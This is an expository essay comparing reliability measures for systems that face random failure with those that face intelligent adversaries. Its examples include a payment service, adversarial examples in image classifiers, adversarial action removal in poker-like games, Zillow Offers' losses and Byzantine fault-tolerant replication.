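# Reliability Metrics for Systems Facing Intelligent Adversaries and for Systems Facing Random Failure

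## How reliability is measured when failures are random

Reliability engineering studies how often products and systems fail and how well people can predict those failures. Engineers in the field usually treat failures as chance events, much as an insurer treats shipwrecks. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the theory to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers who needed to set profitable rates. But many systems also face people who want them to fail, and a measure designed for accidents can be badly misleading about attacks.

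An online payment service faces both random failures and intelligent adversaries. Disks break, network links drop, and customers occasionally send requests that the software mishandles. Fraudsters, meanwhile, look for payments that the service should refuse but will approve. Suppose the operator describes the service as "99.9% reliable", meaning that it handles 999 of every 1,000 requests correctly. At a million requests a day, the owner can expect about a thousand accidental errors and can budget for refunds and support staff. The figure is of little use for predicting fraud, because a fraudster who finds one kind of request that the service mishandles can send that kind and nothing else.

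Even when failures are random, "99.9% reliable" is ambiguous unless the percentage is defined. It could mean that the service handles 99.9% of requests successfully, that it is up 99.9% of the time (which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year), or that it has a 99.9% chance of getting through a given day without an outage.

### The basic measures

Let T be the time at which a system first fails. The reliability function is

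R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the system is still working after time t. Reliability in this sense is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time, or over a stated number of uses, under stated conditions. If a system needs two independent parts and each has reliability R(t), the system's reliability is R(t)², since both must survive.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or per use. For items that are not repaired, NIST defines it more precisely as the rate at which items that have survived to time t fail in the next instant. This rate, written h(t), equals f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the time to failure T and R(t) is the probability that an item survives past t. Because f(t) is the rate at which R(t) falls, h(t) is also the negative derivative of ln R(t).

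For most products a plot of h(t) against age looks like a bathtub. The rate is high at first and drops as units with early defects fail, then stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs again when parts wear out. On the level stretch engineers replace h(t) with a constant λ, and the reliability function follows in two steps. If the derivative of ln R(t) is −λ, and R(0) = 1 because the system starts in working order, then ln R(t) = −λt, and so

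R(t) = exp(−λt).

When the failure rate λ is constant, the mean time to failure is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the same handbook, gives an example with λ = 0.01 failures per hour. The probability that a unit has failed by 100 hours is 0.632, so its reliability at that point is 0.368. The mean time to failure is also 100 hours, which means that nearly two thirds of such units fail before reaching the mean.

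For a system that engineers repair and restart, the corresponding figure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next. If the payment service has 0.001 outages per hour, its MTBF is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a constant rate, its chance of running without an outage is exp(−0.024), or 97.6%, for a day and exp(−0.72), or 49%, for a 30-day month. These chances don't depend on how long the service has already run, so after an outage-free month the chance of another is still 49%.

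Whether the failure rate is constant has to be tested with data, which can easily mislead. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task by itself, are a recent example. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, measured by the time a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, because 0.8³ is about 0.5. Later fits, including Ord's own, pointed to a failure rate that declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why that conclusion is also unsafe. Tasks differ in difficulty, and agents fail early on the hard ones, so those still running are mostly working on easy ones.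 The average rate can therefore fall even if the rate within each task is constant.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, match reliability measures to how systems are used. For a system that continuously controls a dangerous process, the appropriate measure is the rate of failures over time. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system does nothing until an emergency, so the appropriate measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the probability that it fails when it is needed, rather than a rate per hour. For a telephone switch, the measure is availability, the share of time the switch is in service. They suggest that in air traffic control, rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, a difference that total downtime does not show.

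### Why software has a failure probability

Engineers call software failures "systematic" because a program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time in the same circumstances until somebody removes the fault. They contrast these failures with the random failures of hardware, such as a disk wearing out. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the contrast very misleading. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, so the time of the next failure is as uncertain for a program as it is for a disk. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, similarly argues that failure is certain once circumstances activate the fault, but that those circumstances have a probability. An assessor also does not know in advance which inputs the program gets wrong, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a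 user-specific property of large language models*.

The randomness therefore comes from the input distribution, the probabilities with which different inputs reach the system in use. (Software engineers call it the operational profile.) Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let O(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then, in the simplified form that Zhao gives,

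pfd = Σ P(x) O(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. In words, add up the probabilities of the inputs on which the program fails. If the payment service fails only on refunds in currencies without a decimal subunit, and these make up one request in 1,000, its pfd is 0.001. Let the company expand in Japan until such refunds are one request in 20, and the pfd rises to 0.05 without anyone having touched the code.

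Littlewood argues that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, not to the product alone. Zhao reports an example from language models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user would get about 87% correct answers if 90% of their questions resembled the first set and 10% resembled the second, and about 59% if those proportions were reversed.

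The formula also shows why a count of faults is a poor guide to reliability. In data that Adams collected on nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these would cut the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that appears every five years would cut it by 0.2. An engineer concerned only with accidental failures can reasonably leave the 5,000-year faults unfixed.

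### What a clean test buys

Suppose testers draw n inputs at random from the input distribution, run the program on each and see no failure. If the true failure probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and for small p the quantity ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

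p ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons who reported series of operations without complications to use this rule for n above 30. For the payment service, 3,000 clean tests support a claim that the failure probability is below 0.1%, which corresponds to the operator's 99.9% figure. Thirty clean tests support only a claim that it is below 10%.

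For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the same factors in a table reproduced in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. The table lists 3,000 or 4,600 failure-free demands for a pfd below one in 1,000, and ten times as many for a pfd below one in 10,000. This is guidance, not a requirement, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, and the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

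The protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England illustrates the rule. The original target was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 10,000. The software was tested intensively for the licence, but according to Littlewood the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so they could not support a direct claim about the pfd. Experts weighed the tests together with other evidence and settled on one in 1,000, and a second look at the plant's safety case showed that this was enough. After licensing, the software went through a statistical test on the scale of 46,000 demands.

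Rushby estimates that one in 10,000 is also roughly where this method stops being practical. Aircraft makers must show that certain catastrophic failures have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and Rushby cites a calculation that a suitable test campaign could take 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it only even odds of surviving another 1,000. Better statistics will not remove this limit, because the estimates depend on observed failures and reliable systems produce few of them.

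### What the numbers assume

A failure probability or a 3/n bound holds only under certain assumptions about the system and its environment. Four of these assumptions matter most when the system faces an adversary.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that testers must generate each test case with the probability it has in real operation. The distribution of inputs in operation must then stay the same. The expansion into Japan broke this condition, and more testing on the old mix of requests would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Changing the software can also invalidate the evidence.

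**Independent failures.** The figure 3/n comes from multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if one result carries no information about the next. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* compares testing to drawing balls from an urn, where the tester has to put each ball back and stir before drawing again. For a program, this means starting every run from the same state, with nothing left in memory from earlier runs. Three thousand requests replayed from one shop on one afternoon are not 3,000 independent tests. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even a slight correlation can, under worst-case assumptions, produce "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". The formula R(t)² for a system of two parts also assumes independence. Heat or a power surge can violate that assumption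 by affecting both parts together, and an attacker can violate it on purpose.

**Smooth behaviour between tested points.** Makers of electronic parts rarely have time to wait for failures at room temperature, so they test at high temperatures and convert the result. In one of NIST's examples, an hour at 125°C is equivalent to 133 hours at 25°C. The conversion works because heat speeds up the same chemical process that causes failure at room temperature, and because the effect of temperature follows a known curve. Software has no such curve. Littlewood and Strigini observe that programs map inputs to outputs discontinuously, and that they fail on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A program may handle payments of £99.99 and £100.01 correctly but fail on £100.00. Language models can be just as abrupt. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues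 in which changing the format of a prompt but not its meaning shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The 3/n bound does not require smoothness because it relies on random sampling, but any argument that extends results from a few tested points to their neighbours does.

**Inputs independent of the system's weaknesses.** In the formula for pfd, P(x) and O(x) have separate origins. Customers choose payments for their own reasons and don't know which ones the software mishandles, so a payment is no more likely to be made because the software would mishandle it. This condition obviously holds for accidental failures, but it is the first one a fraudster violates.

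### Adversaries and threat models

An adversary is an agent that chooses its actions to make the system fail. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) distinguishes two fields that protect something from an undesired event: safety, where the system itself causes the harm, and security, where an attacker does. An adaptive attacker changes its method in response to the defence and the results of earlier attempts, like a fraudster who tries £400 after a £500 payment bounces. The next input then depends on the last result, so the operator has neither a fixed input distribution P(x) to sample from nor a series of independent trials.

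No useful measurement covers an adversary with no limits, who could bribe the operator's staff or buy the company. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For the payment service, it might describe a criminal who wants to cash out stolen cards, knows the published rules but not the code, and can open 200 accounts over a month. That last limit is the attack budget, which can be set in queries, computation, time, money or components disabled. It partly replaces the operating hours in an ordinary reliability claim. If the criminal can open 20,000 accounts instead of 200, the operator has a different claim to test, even though the software and its honest customers are the same.

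## Why a failure rate misleads once an opponent chooses the inputs

Once a fraudster chooses the requests, the probabilities P(x) in the formula for pfd no longer describe the traffic. The expected loss then depends on which inputs the fraudster can send and how well they can search among them.

### Average, worst-case and search-limited loss

Let f(x) be the loss when input x arrives. It could be a sum of money, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average loss is

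E[f(x)] = Σ P(x) f(x),

which equals the pfd when losses are 0 or 1. The worst-case loss is

max f(x), taken over every x in A,

where A is the set of inputs that the threat model permits. P(x) has dropped out of the second formula, so an input that customers send once a century counts as much as one they send every second. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, note the usual complaint about each measure: the worst case is too pessimistic and the average is not robust enough.

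Real attackers have budgets, and few of them find the worst input. If an attacker has k tries and uses them on inputs x₁ to xₖ, the search-limited loss is

L(k) = E[max(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))].

An attacker who makes a single try, drawn from P(x), causes the average loss. As k grows, L(k) rises or stays level, and it never exceeds the worst-case loss. It belongs to a system and an attacker together, because a cleverer search gives a higher L(k) on the same software. (The success rate of N attempts on a language model is a quantity of this kind.)

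People often report the result of a limited search as if it were the worst case. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes the two for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier is adversarially robust at an input if no input within a permitted distance of it makes the classifier fail. The attack failure rate measures only how often a particular attack program fails to find such an input. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that point, but a failed attack proves little because a better program might have succeeded.

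The forum discussion *Can noise have power?* reprints an exchange between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, about whether the worst case is worth calculating when nobody is attacking. Yudkowsky holds that anyone who knows the input distribution should use it, and that preparing for the worst case in a harmless environment makes little sense. Aaronson replies that programmers rarely know the distribution, so they do better not to assume one. The payment service has years of logs of accidental errors, which favours Yudkowsky's advice for those errors. Logs help much less with fraud, because next month's fraudulent requests will depend on which weaknesses the fraudsters have found.

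The same discussion includes a puzzle about defenders who use chance themselves, adapted here to payments. Either one or two of three payments are fraudulent, and an inspector must guess which number is right after opening only one payment. If the frauds fall at random, an inspector who always opens the first payment and guesses that most are like it is right two times in three. A fraudster who knows this habit can put the payment that differs from the other two first, and the inspector is then wrong every time. If the inspector picks the payment with a secret roll of a die, the chance of being right returns to two in three, however the fraudster arranges the payments. A fraudster who sees the roll before arranging them can again make the inspector wrong every time.

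### One failing input among a million

The payment service accepts amounts from £0.01 to £10,485.76, which makes 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible amounts in pence. Suppose it wrongly approves exactly one of them, and honest requests are spread evenly over the range. Its failure rate is then just under one in a million, about a thousand times lower than the 0.1% implied by the operator's 99.9% figure. Three thousand random tests would miss the fault 99.7% of the time.

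A fraudster who knows only that some amount fails can try amounts one by one without repeats. The failing amount is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so the search takes about 524,000 tries on average. If the fraudster has 200 accounts, and each allows ten payments before the service closes it, the fraudster gets 2,000 tries and has a 0.19% chance of success.

Now suppose the service takes slightly longer to refuse amounts above the failing one, perhaps because of how the software stores its rules. The fraudster tries an amount in the middle of the range, times the refusal and discards half of the candidates. Each further try halves what remains, and after 20 tries only one amount is left. The fraudster needs two accounts to find it and can use all the others to exploit it.

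| Measure | Loss (1 = certain failure) |
|---|---|
| Average loss per request | 0.00000095 |
| Search-limited loss, 2,000 blind tries | 0.0019 |
| Search-limited loss, 2,000 tries that each yield one bit | 1 |
| Worst-case loss | 1 |

Doubling the number of amounts would halve the failure rate and double the length of the blind search, but it would add only one try to the guided search. With 2⁴⁰ amounts, the failure rate is below one in a trillion, but the guided search still takes only 40 tries. Making all refusals take the same time would help the operator far more. It wouldn't change the failure rate, but it would force the fraudster back to blind search, at least until they find another clue.

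Rice and colleagues propose a scale that runs from the average to the worst case. They raise the loss to a power q, average the result and take the q-th root. At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. For the payment service it equals 2^(−20/q), which is about one in a million at q = 1, one half at q = 20 and close to 1 when q is very large. The choice of q sets how much weight rare failures get, but it does not correspond directly to an attacker's budget. They also found that plain random sampling estimates the measure badly at high q, because the inputs that dominate it rarely appear in a sample.

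### What continuity changes

Image classifiers assign labels such as "cat" to pictures. Their scores vary smoothly with the pixel values, so an attacker who knows a classifier's internals can calculate which small change to each pixel does most to produce an error. Researchers call the resulting pictures adversarial examples. Smoothness also helps the tester, because failures then tend to fill regions rather than occur at isolated points. The failure rate under random noise therefore gives some indication of how close the nearest failure region is to the original picture.

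Treat a picture as a point with n coordinates, one for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels near this point is a flat plane at distance d, and that everything beyond the plane is an error. The error region is then a half-space. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can carry the picture across, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are. The failure rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

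μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = σ|Φ⁻¹(μ)|,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and μ is below one half.

If a system fails on μ = 1% of inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A 224 by 224 pixel picture in three colours has n = 150,528 coordinates, so the noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 39. The attacker therefore needs a change less than a hundredth as long as random noise that causes no error 99 times in 100. Cutting the failure rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only moves the nearest error to 0.48, which roughly doubles the distance the attacker has to cover.

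This geometry has been familiar for a decade. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to attack by a factor proportional to √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to curved boundaries, with bounds that depend on curvature. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked the half-space formula against real neural networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed and used a gradient-based search to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples were no closer than expected from the networks' ordinary errors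 in noise.

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the error region. If noise causes errors at rate μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σ|Φ⁻¹(μ)| of an error. The theorem limits how robust a classifier can be on the noisy copies, but it guarantees no minimum robustness and doesn't cover the original picture. A small pocket of errors can lie close to the original and add almost nothing to the failure rate. In one of their examples, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula estimated that the nearest poodle error was at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. They also report an exception among networks that read handwritten digits, where training against attacks improved resistance to small changes without improving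 performance in noise.

Later experiments show how little a tester learns from noise of moderate size. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, attacked a standard network, ResNet50, on pictures from the ImageNet collection and succeeded on 94.2% of them. They then gave each vulnerable picture 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as the successful attack. Only 2.5% of those pictures changed label even once. For a flat boundary at distance ε, they prove that a random change of length up to δ crosses it with probability at most

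½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If the boundary is flat, random noise ten times as long as the attack has a chance of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ of crossing it in a picture with 150,528 coordinates. The few pictures that flipped probably had curved boundaries, or errors closer than the one the attack found. This result is compatible with Ford and colleagues' result, because in the half-space example the noise had to be about 170 times as long as the attack to cause failure even 1% of the time.

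*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods across 229 models. Two versions of one network, trained on small pictures in ten categories, performed almost equally well in noise. When noise was added to pictures that each version had classified correctly, the version trained on random noise kept the right label on 99.12% of the noisy copies, and the version trained on attacks kept it on 99.63%. Under a strong attack, the noise-trained version classified none of the test pictures correctly, while the attack-trained version classified 46.34% correctly. On unaltered pictures, the attack-trained version was less accurate, at 83.8% compared with 94.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks generally makes a network robust to noise as well, but not the reverse.

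Noise tests are still useful in this setting. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that made gradient-based searches for errors fail without removing the errors. None of these defences improved performance in noise, so a quick test with random noise would have raised suspicion.

### Software and games

Most software has no boundary that a tester can measure. Parnas (1985) made the classic argument for this in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Parnas wrote that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output. Engineers can analyse such a system mathematically and test that its parts stay within their normal range. Early digital systems were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has a great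 many states but consists largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test one at a time. Software also has a vast number of states, but it has little repetition and no continuity.

Parnas overestimated the protection that continuity gives. An image classifier's scores are continuous, yet changing each of 150,528 colour values by 0.0006 in the right direction is enough to cover the distance of 0.23 in the earlier example. Continuity did make it possible to estimate that distance from a failure rate. No such estimate is possible for the payment service, where changing one digit, or one bit, can turn a refusal into an approval. The service's failure rate would be one in 1,048,576 whether the one failing amount was a penny above a customer's usual payment or thousands of pounds away from it.

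The missile shield also had an opponent, who would choose the decoys and could disable sensors and communication links. The designers therefore could not know which components would be working during an attack, and Parnas thought that they could not predict even the worst case with any confidence. In the terms used for the payment service, they did not know the set A. Parnas had seen software cope well with broken components only under certain conditions, all of which an attacker can violate. These included past experience showing which failures were likely, and those failures being rare and independent.

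Games are similarly abrupt. One wrong king move can turn a drawn chess endgame into a lost one, and a player's win rate against ordinary opponents does not show whether such a mistake is waiting to be found. (Exploitability, the usual measure for games, asks instead what a best-responding opponent could gain.)

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) compares random and adversarial removal of actions in the same games. Kujur trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself, on versions of Leduc poker, a simplified game with two betting rounds and three actions. Kujur then removed some of the legal actions available to one agent, the victim. Random removal took away each action with a fixed probability. Adversarial removal used a second neural network, which received information about the victim's situation, including its private card, and could remove one action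 at each decision. This network was trained by trial and error to make the victim lose. The victim was given no information about the removals but continued to learn while they were in force.

| Situations the victim can face | Loss per hand, nothing removed | Random removal | Adversarial removal | Ratio of losses | Ratio of added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 2.57 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
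| 389 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.74 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 1,496 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 3.19 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 5,531 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Kujur reports that the ratio of losses rises from 2.2 to 4.8 and describes the adversary's advantage as growing with the size of the game. Nearly all of the growth comes between the first two sizes. In the last column, which subtracts what the victim lost with nothing removed, the advantage falls at the largest size. Much of the change in the ratio also comes from random removal doing about half as much harm in the larger games, while adversarial removal did only slightly more. With four sizes and five training runs at each, the experiment supports a large advantage for the adversary but not a law about how it scales.

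The adversary might have done more damage only because it removed actions in more situations. Kujur tested this in the smallest Leduc game, with a simpler type of agent, by making random removal affect exactly as many situations as the adversary did. The adversary still caused 2.24 times the loss. When it could see only public information, it did less damage, but still clearly more than random removal (1.71 per hand against 0.98). Its advantage was smaller in two games other than poker, at 1.9 times in a chase across a grid and 1.4 times in a contest to collect resources. All of these games have at most five actions, and the threat model gives the attacker a lot of power by letting it control which moves the game allows.

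These figures also reflect only the attacks that the search found, so the worst case may be higher. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with six situations for the victim, Kujur varied how many of them the adversary could affect. With four situations affected, the victim lost 0.41 per hand under random removal but only 0.28 against the trained adversary. A perfect adversary could have copied whatever random removal did, so the trained one had failed to find the best attack. A tester who relied on it would have underestimated the danger.

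### Selection by better-informed sellers

An opponent can also defeat a measure by deciding which cases reach the system. Consider a company that buys N houses to resell, where each purchase has an independent probability p of making a profit. For any fraction ξ below p, the chance that no more than ξN purchases are profitable is at most

exp(−N J(ξ)), where J(ξ) = ξ ln(ξ/p) + (1 − ξ) ln((1 − ξ)/(1 − p)).

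This result comes from large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly extreme averages become unlikely as the sample grows. With p = 0.6, the chance that at most half of the purchases make money is no more than 13% for 100 houses and no more than about one in 700 million for 1,000 houses. A manager could reasonably conclude that buying more houses makes the business safer.

The probability shrinks exponentially with N, but the exponent N J(ξ) grows only in proportion to N. For 1,000 houses it is 20.4, or about 29 bits. Loosely speaking, this is the least information somebody would need to bring about the bad outcome on purpose. A thousand owners who each decide whether to accept an offer can easily supply that much between them. The guided search had the same structure, since it took only 20 answers to reach an outcome with odds of one in a million.

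Suppose the 60% applies to all the houses on which the company makes an offer, and each house would bring a profit or a loss of $20,000. If every owner accepted, the company would make an average of $4,000 per house. But owners know about details, such as a damp cellar or a fine view, that the company's pricing algorithm doesn't include. If owners whose houses would be profitable accept only a quarter of the time, and the rest always accept, then out of every 100 offers the company buys 15 good houses and 40 bad ones, and loses about $9,100 per house. The mathematics is still correct, but p is now 0.27, so buying more houses makes an overall loss more certain. The owners are not adversaries in the strict sense, since none of them wants the company to fail, but they turn its average profit into a loss by using private knowledge to decide whether to accept.

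Some commentators attribute the end of Zillow Offers to what economists call adverse selection. Through this programme, the US property company Zillow used its valuation algorithm to buy houses quickly and resell them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow was closing the programme, which lost about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. A Bank of America review of more than 300 of the homes found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities, according to Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* argues that Zillow's purchasing strategy virtually guaranteed that it would get the homes it had most overrated.

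That account is an unproven interpretation. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school case, presents adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. The best evidence for it concerns algorithmic home buyers in general. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020) that such companies avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to price from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they did buy. Amit Seru, one of these economists, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that an offer based on the average price appeals most to owners whose homes have hidden flaws.

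Zillow's chief executive gave a different explanation, that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. *Priced to Sell* (2021), an analysis from the month before the closure, similarly points to Zillow overpaying for too many houses in a cooling market. It found Zillow's 250 listings in Phoenix priced at a median of 6.2% below what the company had paid. Adverse selection should produce the worst losses on houses with flaws that the algorithm could not detect, whereas a forecasting error should affect most houses bought in the same city at the same time. Both could have happened, since an algorithm that is slow to adjust to falling prices makes offers that well-informed owners are glad to accept. A forecasting error would have invalidated the exponential bound even without any selection by sellers, because the bound assumes independent purchases, and losses on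 9,680 houses bought on the same mistaken forecast would be strongly correlated.

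## Redundancy under accident and under attack

The bound on house purchases relied on many independent outcomes averaging out. Engineers rely on a similar effect when they add spare components. Suppose the payment service runs its approval software on three machines, called replicas, and acts on the majority answer. Each replica gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two replicas fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. The sum is

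3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, so voting makes a wrong answer about 34 times less likely.

The gain from redundancy depends on the replicas failing independently. If all three run the same software and a fraudster finds a payment that one of them wrongly approves, all three will approve it. Even if only a tenth of each replica's failures are shared by all three, a majority of replicas that each fail 1% of the time fails with probability 0.0012, about four times the figure for full independence.

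Majority voting can make a system less reliable even when its replicas fail independently. If each of three replicas fails with probability p, the majority fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p only when p is below one half. At p = 0.6, the majority fails 64.8% of the time. Operators would not deploy hardware that unreliable, but a persistent attacker with enough time can raise the chance of having breached any given machine to 60% or more.

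### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

The simple vote assumes that something trustworthy counts the answers. Replicas that keep a shared ledger of customers' balances have to agree among themselves, and the number of replicas needed depends on how the faulty ones behave. A replica with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault can send anything, including conflicting messages to different replicas. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Damaged hardware occasionally produces Byzantine faults by accident, and an attacker who controls a machine can produce them on purpose.

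Suppose a customer with £500 tries to spend it twice, and let f be the number of faulty replicas the payment service must tolerate. If replicas can fail only by crashing and f = 1, three are enough. The service approves a payment once two of the three have recorded it. It can't wait for all three, because one may have crashed, and on a network with unpredictable delays a crashed replica looks just like a slow one. Any two pairs of the three replicas share at least one member, which has recorded the first payment and rejects the second. In general, a service with n replicas can wait for only n − f answers, and two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. The smallest n that guarantees a shared member is therefore 2f + 1.

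A fraudster who controls the shared replica can make it confirm both payments. The two groups must therefore share at least f + 1 replicas to ensure that at least one shared replica is honest. Their minimum overlap is n − 2f, and setting this equal to f + 1 gives n = 3f + 1. For f = 1, the service needs four replicas and three confirmations for each payment. Any two groups of three then share at least two replicas, and the fraudster controls at most one of them.

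Lamport and colleagues showed that three generals cannot cope with one traitor, even if every message sent arrives and everyone notices when one is missing. If a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat, the first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. The commander may be loyal, so the lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat, so a traitorous commander can split the two by sending them opposite orders. A fourth general solves the problem, because three lieutenants can compare what they received and follow the majority. More generally, 3m generals cannot cope with m traitors. If they could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of m generals.

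These numbers depend on how the replicas communicate. If generals can detect missing messages and sign their own with signatures nobody can forge, they can cope with any number of traitors, since a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. On a network with unpredictable delays, a system still needs 3f + 1 replicas even with signatures, because a dishonest replica can sign two contradictory confirmations. Brandão and Bessani (2011), in *On the Reliability and Availability of Systems Tolerant to Stealth Intrusion*, list protocols that need only f + 1 replicas for crash faults when delays have a known limit, and others that need 2f + 1 for Byzantine faults when delays are limited or each machine contains a trusted component.

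### Assumption coverage

A protocol with 3f + 1 replicas guarantees agreement as long as no more than f are faulty. The probability that this condition holds in practice is the assumption coverage. For random hardware faults it is easy to estimate. If four replicas fail independently with probability 0.01 each, the chance that two or more fail is 0.0006, so the coverage is 99.94%. (The three-way vote did slightly better, at 0.0003, because it tolerated the same single failure with fewer machines that could fail.)

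Gaertner (2003), in *Byzantine Failures and Security*, notes that the coverage is much harder to compute when the faults come from attackers. Nobody has a failure rate for break-ins that applies to both a bored teenager and an intelligence agency. Gaertner therefore estimates a design's reliability separately for attackers of different strengths. The choice of f = 1 or f = 2 alone does not show whether an attacker will stop at that many faults.

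Gaertner also warns that Byzantine fault tolerance does not provide secrecy. If every replica holds a readable copy of the ledger, a thief who wants the customers' details needs to breach only one. If each machine independently has a 1% chance of being breached, going from one machine to four raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 3.9%, although it lowers the chance of a corrupted ledger to 0.06%.

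### When replication shortens a system's life

Brandão and Bessani studied undetected break-ins, after which machines stay breached. In their model, an attacker breaches each machine under attack at a constant rate λ, so a single machine lasts 1/λ on average. The system fails as soon as more than f machines are breached.

Now take four machines that tolerate one breach, and suppose the attacker works on all of them at once. The first breach comes at rate 4λ, after an average of 1/(4λ). Three healthy machines remain, so the second breach takes another 1/(3λ) on average. The mean lifetime is

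1/(4λ) + 1/(3λ) = 7/(12λ) ≈ 0.58/λ,

which is 42% shorter than the lifetime of one machine. If the attacker has to take the machines one at a time, each breach takes 1/λ and the system lasts 2/λ.

| Machines | Breaches tolerated | Mean lifetime, attacked one at a time | Mean lifetime, attacked all at once | Chance of surviving to time 0.2, all at once | To time 0.5 | To time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
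| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 91% | 66% | 31% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 85% | 49% | 14% |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.51 | 88% | 43% | 7% |

Going from four machines to seven shortens the mean lifetime under simultaneous attack further, and for very large systems with n = 3f + 1 it approaches 0.41/λ. Replication lengthens the mean lifetime of a very large system only if the system can tolerate breaches of more than about 63% of its machines, but general Byzantine protocols tolerate fewer than a third.

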